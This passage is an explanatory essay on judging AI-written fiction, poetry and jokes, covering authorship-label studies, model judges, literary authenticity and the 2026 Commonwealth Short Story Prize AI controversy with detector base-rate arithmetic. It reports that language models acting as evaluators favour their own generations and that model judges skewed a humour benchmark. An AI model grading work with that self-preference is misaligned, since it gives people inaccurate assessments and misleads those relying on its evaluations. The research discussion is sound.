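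Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin's *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgements of prose. It compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many different ways, with GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled as human-written. They shifted the choices of thirteen language models by 34.3 points on the same task.

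An effect of that size could turn a narrow majority for an AI passage into a majority against it, but it couldn't explain why a reader thinks one text is superb and another worthless. Labels also influence what people choose to read. Michel argues that nobody would have cared about OpenAI's story if a literary magazine had published it under a human name. An AI label can therefore bring a story many more readers even if it lowers the story's ratings. The experiments can't measure this effect on readership, because participants read whatever the researchers give them.

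People's guesses about authorship can be wrong too. Zvi replied to OpenAI's story with a deliberately overwrought parody, and several readers hinted that they suspected an AI had written it.

### Can a model settle the argument?

A language model's verdict may not settle differences of taste. Zvi includes one from Claude 3.7, which called OpenAI's story "a brilliant, self-aware meditation". Claude shares much of its training text with the model that wrote the story, and developers trained both to produce answers that people like. Claude may therefore rate highly the habits that irritated Michel.

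Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found this kind of bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Models gave their own summaries of news articles higher marks than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. A model can favour its own writing even when nothing labels it as such, and DramaBench, where one of the models being tested also did the marking, had no protection against this.

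In *HumorGen*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes that Ajayi and Mitra used to train their model, and later ranked the trained model against its rivals. The model's high ranking therefore partly measures how well it learned to write jokes that Llama ranks highly. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, put the models in much the same order. But HumorGen began as a small Qwen 2.5 model and was trained partly on a larger one's jokes, so the second judge wasn't independent of it either.

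The human raters provide only a weak check. The Llama judge picked the same joke as most of them for 35 of the 60 pairs, or 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 71 per cent. If the published figures are right, it did no better than chance on the 19 pairs where all three raters agreed, matching them on only about nine, even though those pairs had the clearest human preference.

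This affects one of the paper's more surprising conclusions, that model-written jokes were better training material than a professional comedian's. When Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. The jokes it wrote afterwards do look feeble. In one, a non-alcoholic spirit joins a gym to "build some serious strength". But the rating came from a model judge, and the human raters never saw those jokes, so we don't know whether people would have rated them so much lower.

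Models can still be useful readers. Holyoak gave "The Sifter" to GPT-5, which couldn't have seen it in training, and found nothing to disagree with in its analysis. But a model that explains a poem well may still be unable to tell a good poem from a fairly good one, much as GPT-3.5 could explain jokes better than it could invent them.

### Who is moving the goalposts?

Critics often raise the standard once a machine has met the old one, and enthusiasts object that this is unfair. Rohit, an admirer of OpenAI's story whom Zvi quotes, complained that critics kept comparing it with exceptional work by David Foster Wallace and Jorge Luis Borges. Zvi thought that AI couldn't yet write good fiction, and that almost no people could either.

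Raising a standard is fair when something that plainly lacks the ability can meet the old one. ELIZA could produce a sympathetic-looking reply just by rearranging people's sentences, so it was fair to ask for more. Adding Ullman's transparent bag to the theory of mind tests was fair for the same reason, but people also failed half of the questions of that kind. Critics are being evasive if they count such a mistake against a machine but excuse it in a person.

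The same reasoning applies to poetry. Porter and Machery showed that inexperienced readers can prefer quick imitations to the work of famous poets, so critics can reasonably ask for more experienced judges. But if expert readers, judging blind, also came to prefer a model's poems, a critic who objected that the model had never been in love would no longer be discussing the quality of the poems.

Some people have held that view all along. In 1949 the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Holyoak quotes, said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Someone who still thinks so has not changed their standard, but no poem could show that a machine had met it, because a poem doesn't show what its author felt.

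The right standard also depends on the claim. Altman said the model was good at creative writing, so it was fair of Michel to ask whether a decent magazine would take the story. Borges would be a fair comparison if someone claimed that AI had caught up with the greatest writers. If the claim is only that a new model writes better than the last one, the right comparison is the last model's story from the same prompt, which Altman didn't post.

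Choosing a standard before seeing the work makes the standard harder to evade, but people can still honestly disagree about whether the work meets it. Even the bet on picture prompts, which had written terms and a referee, led to arguments about how orange a ball could be and still count as red.

### Does art need a human maker?

Many critics of AI art care about where a work comes from as well as what it is like. Holyoak explains this by comparing a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, however it was made. But a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, and an identical mark made with a tool is a fake. Holyoak thinks art is partly like a footprint, because a poem is supposed to express a real person's experience. Michel similarly argues that people never judge art purely on its own merits. They look at a photorealistic painting differently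 from a photograph, even if the two are hard to tell apart.

This is a reasonable view about value, and it would explain why an AI label lowers ratings of the same work. But we can't infer from it what models can write. If Holyoak and a model independently wrote the same poem, only his would be authentic on this view, but a forecast that models would be able to write such a poem would still have come true. Holyoak accepts much of this. He allows that a better model with suitable training might have written "The Sifter", and that plenty of popular songs and scripts don't need to be authentic to succeed.

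One of his arguments does concern ability. He drew on particular experiences to write the poem, including the fire that destroyed his house, the first look his newborn son gave him, and sea grass swaying off a Swedish island. A model has no such experiences, so it may use the images most common in other poems. If so, its poems should seem worse even to readers who don't know who wrote them, which a blind comparison could test. Researchers could also give a model a poet's notebooks. If its poems then improved greatly, the problem would have been more a lack of material than of feelings.

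A human author can also matter for practical reasons. The programmer Simon Willison didn't want to put effort into reading a story unless another person had already made sure it was worth the time. A good editor could meet that objection by choosing among AI stories. The policy writer Dean Ball replied that AI might eventually predict people's tastes better than they can. Neither kind of selection could satisfy someone who wants to hear from another human being.

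### What can literary prizes show?

A literary prize looks like a natural experiment, since judges choose among thousands of entries knowing little about who wrote them. Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award comes closest because it accepts stories written with AI. Of about 1,450 entries for the award given in 2016, 11 involved AI, and the judges weren't told which. One of the 11, *The Day a Computer Writes a Novel*, passed the first round of judging but didn't win. A team led by Hitoshi Matsubara had planned its plot and supplied much of the material, so people deserve most of the credit for the result.

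Because the rules allow AI, entrants have little reason to hide that they used it, so the organisers can count the AI-assisted stories and track how far they advance. In contests where using AI would cause a scandal, entrants who use it have a strong reason to hide it, and those who don't may face accusations that are hard to disprove.

In May 2026, the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the winner for the Caribbean, and Granta published it online. Within days, readers accused him of using AI. Nazir insists that the story is his own work (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). He told The Observer that he has health conditions and writes with speech-to-text software, then edits minimally at the keyboard, according to RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026).

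Readers disagreed about the prose as well as its origin. The Caribbean judge, Sharma Taylor, praised its "restraint and quiet authority". New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) complained that something hums, moans or falls silent in nearly every sentence, and that chatbots write this way when asked to be literary. But it found some sentences too strange for a chatbot. It cited research suggesting that people have picked up words such as "delve" from ChatGPT and use them in conversation, so a person could write like a machine without using one. It mainly criticised judges who admire such prose, whoever wrote it.

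Several people used software to check whether AI had written the story. Sigrid Rausing (2026), Granta's publisher, described showing it to Claude. Claude's response was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but it also included examples of odd, specific details that models rarely produce without prompting. Rausing acknowledged that the verdict might reflect a bias in the AI, and that the truth might never come out. A chatbot's answer is also only one sample, and its error rate on this task is unknown. Others posted a score of 100 per cent AI-generated from the detector Pangram.

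Such a score is not the probability that an AI wrote the text. That depends partly on how many entrants use AI. Imagine a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI stories and wrongly flags one human story in 200, and suppose it checks all 7,806 entries for a prize:

| Share of entries written by AI | AI stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Chance that a flagged story is by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
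| 10% | 703 | 35 | 95% |
| 1% | 70 | 39 | 65% |

These error rates are invented, and real ones vary with the kind of writing. A detector that rarely makes mistakes with newspaper articles might make more with dictated fiction that draws on Trinidadian speech. Passing the test doesn't prove that a person wrote something either, because the detector Pangram missed nearly all the passages by Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

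The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, hadn't used AI detectors before choosing the winners. ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* reported the Foundation as saying that, without a reliable detector, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". The Foundation didn't use detectors in its investigation either, because of concerns about feeding writers' unpublished work into AI tools and because detectors can't give conclusive evidence on their own. It interviewed all five regional winners and examined their notes, drafts and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) announced that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used" to write the stories. Eight days later, Nazir became the overall winner. Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026) quotes the chair of the judges,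 Louise Doughty, calling the story original and deeply moving.

Drafts are better evidence than a detector's score because they show how a story developed. But the Foundation announced its conclusion without publishing the drafts, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. If it is right, many confident readers mistook a person's style for a machine's, and the prize is no evidence of how well AI can write. Someone who rejects the finding might count the same prize as a triumph for AI. A prize is therefore poor evidence of AI's ability unless people know how the winner worked.

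The Commonwealth Foundation has since postponed the opening of its next competition to January 2027 while it reviews its rules, according to its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). It could ask entrants to keep their drafts and declare any help from AI when they submit, so that evidence exists before anyone makes an accusation.
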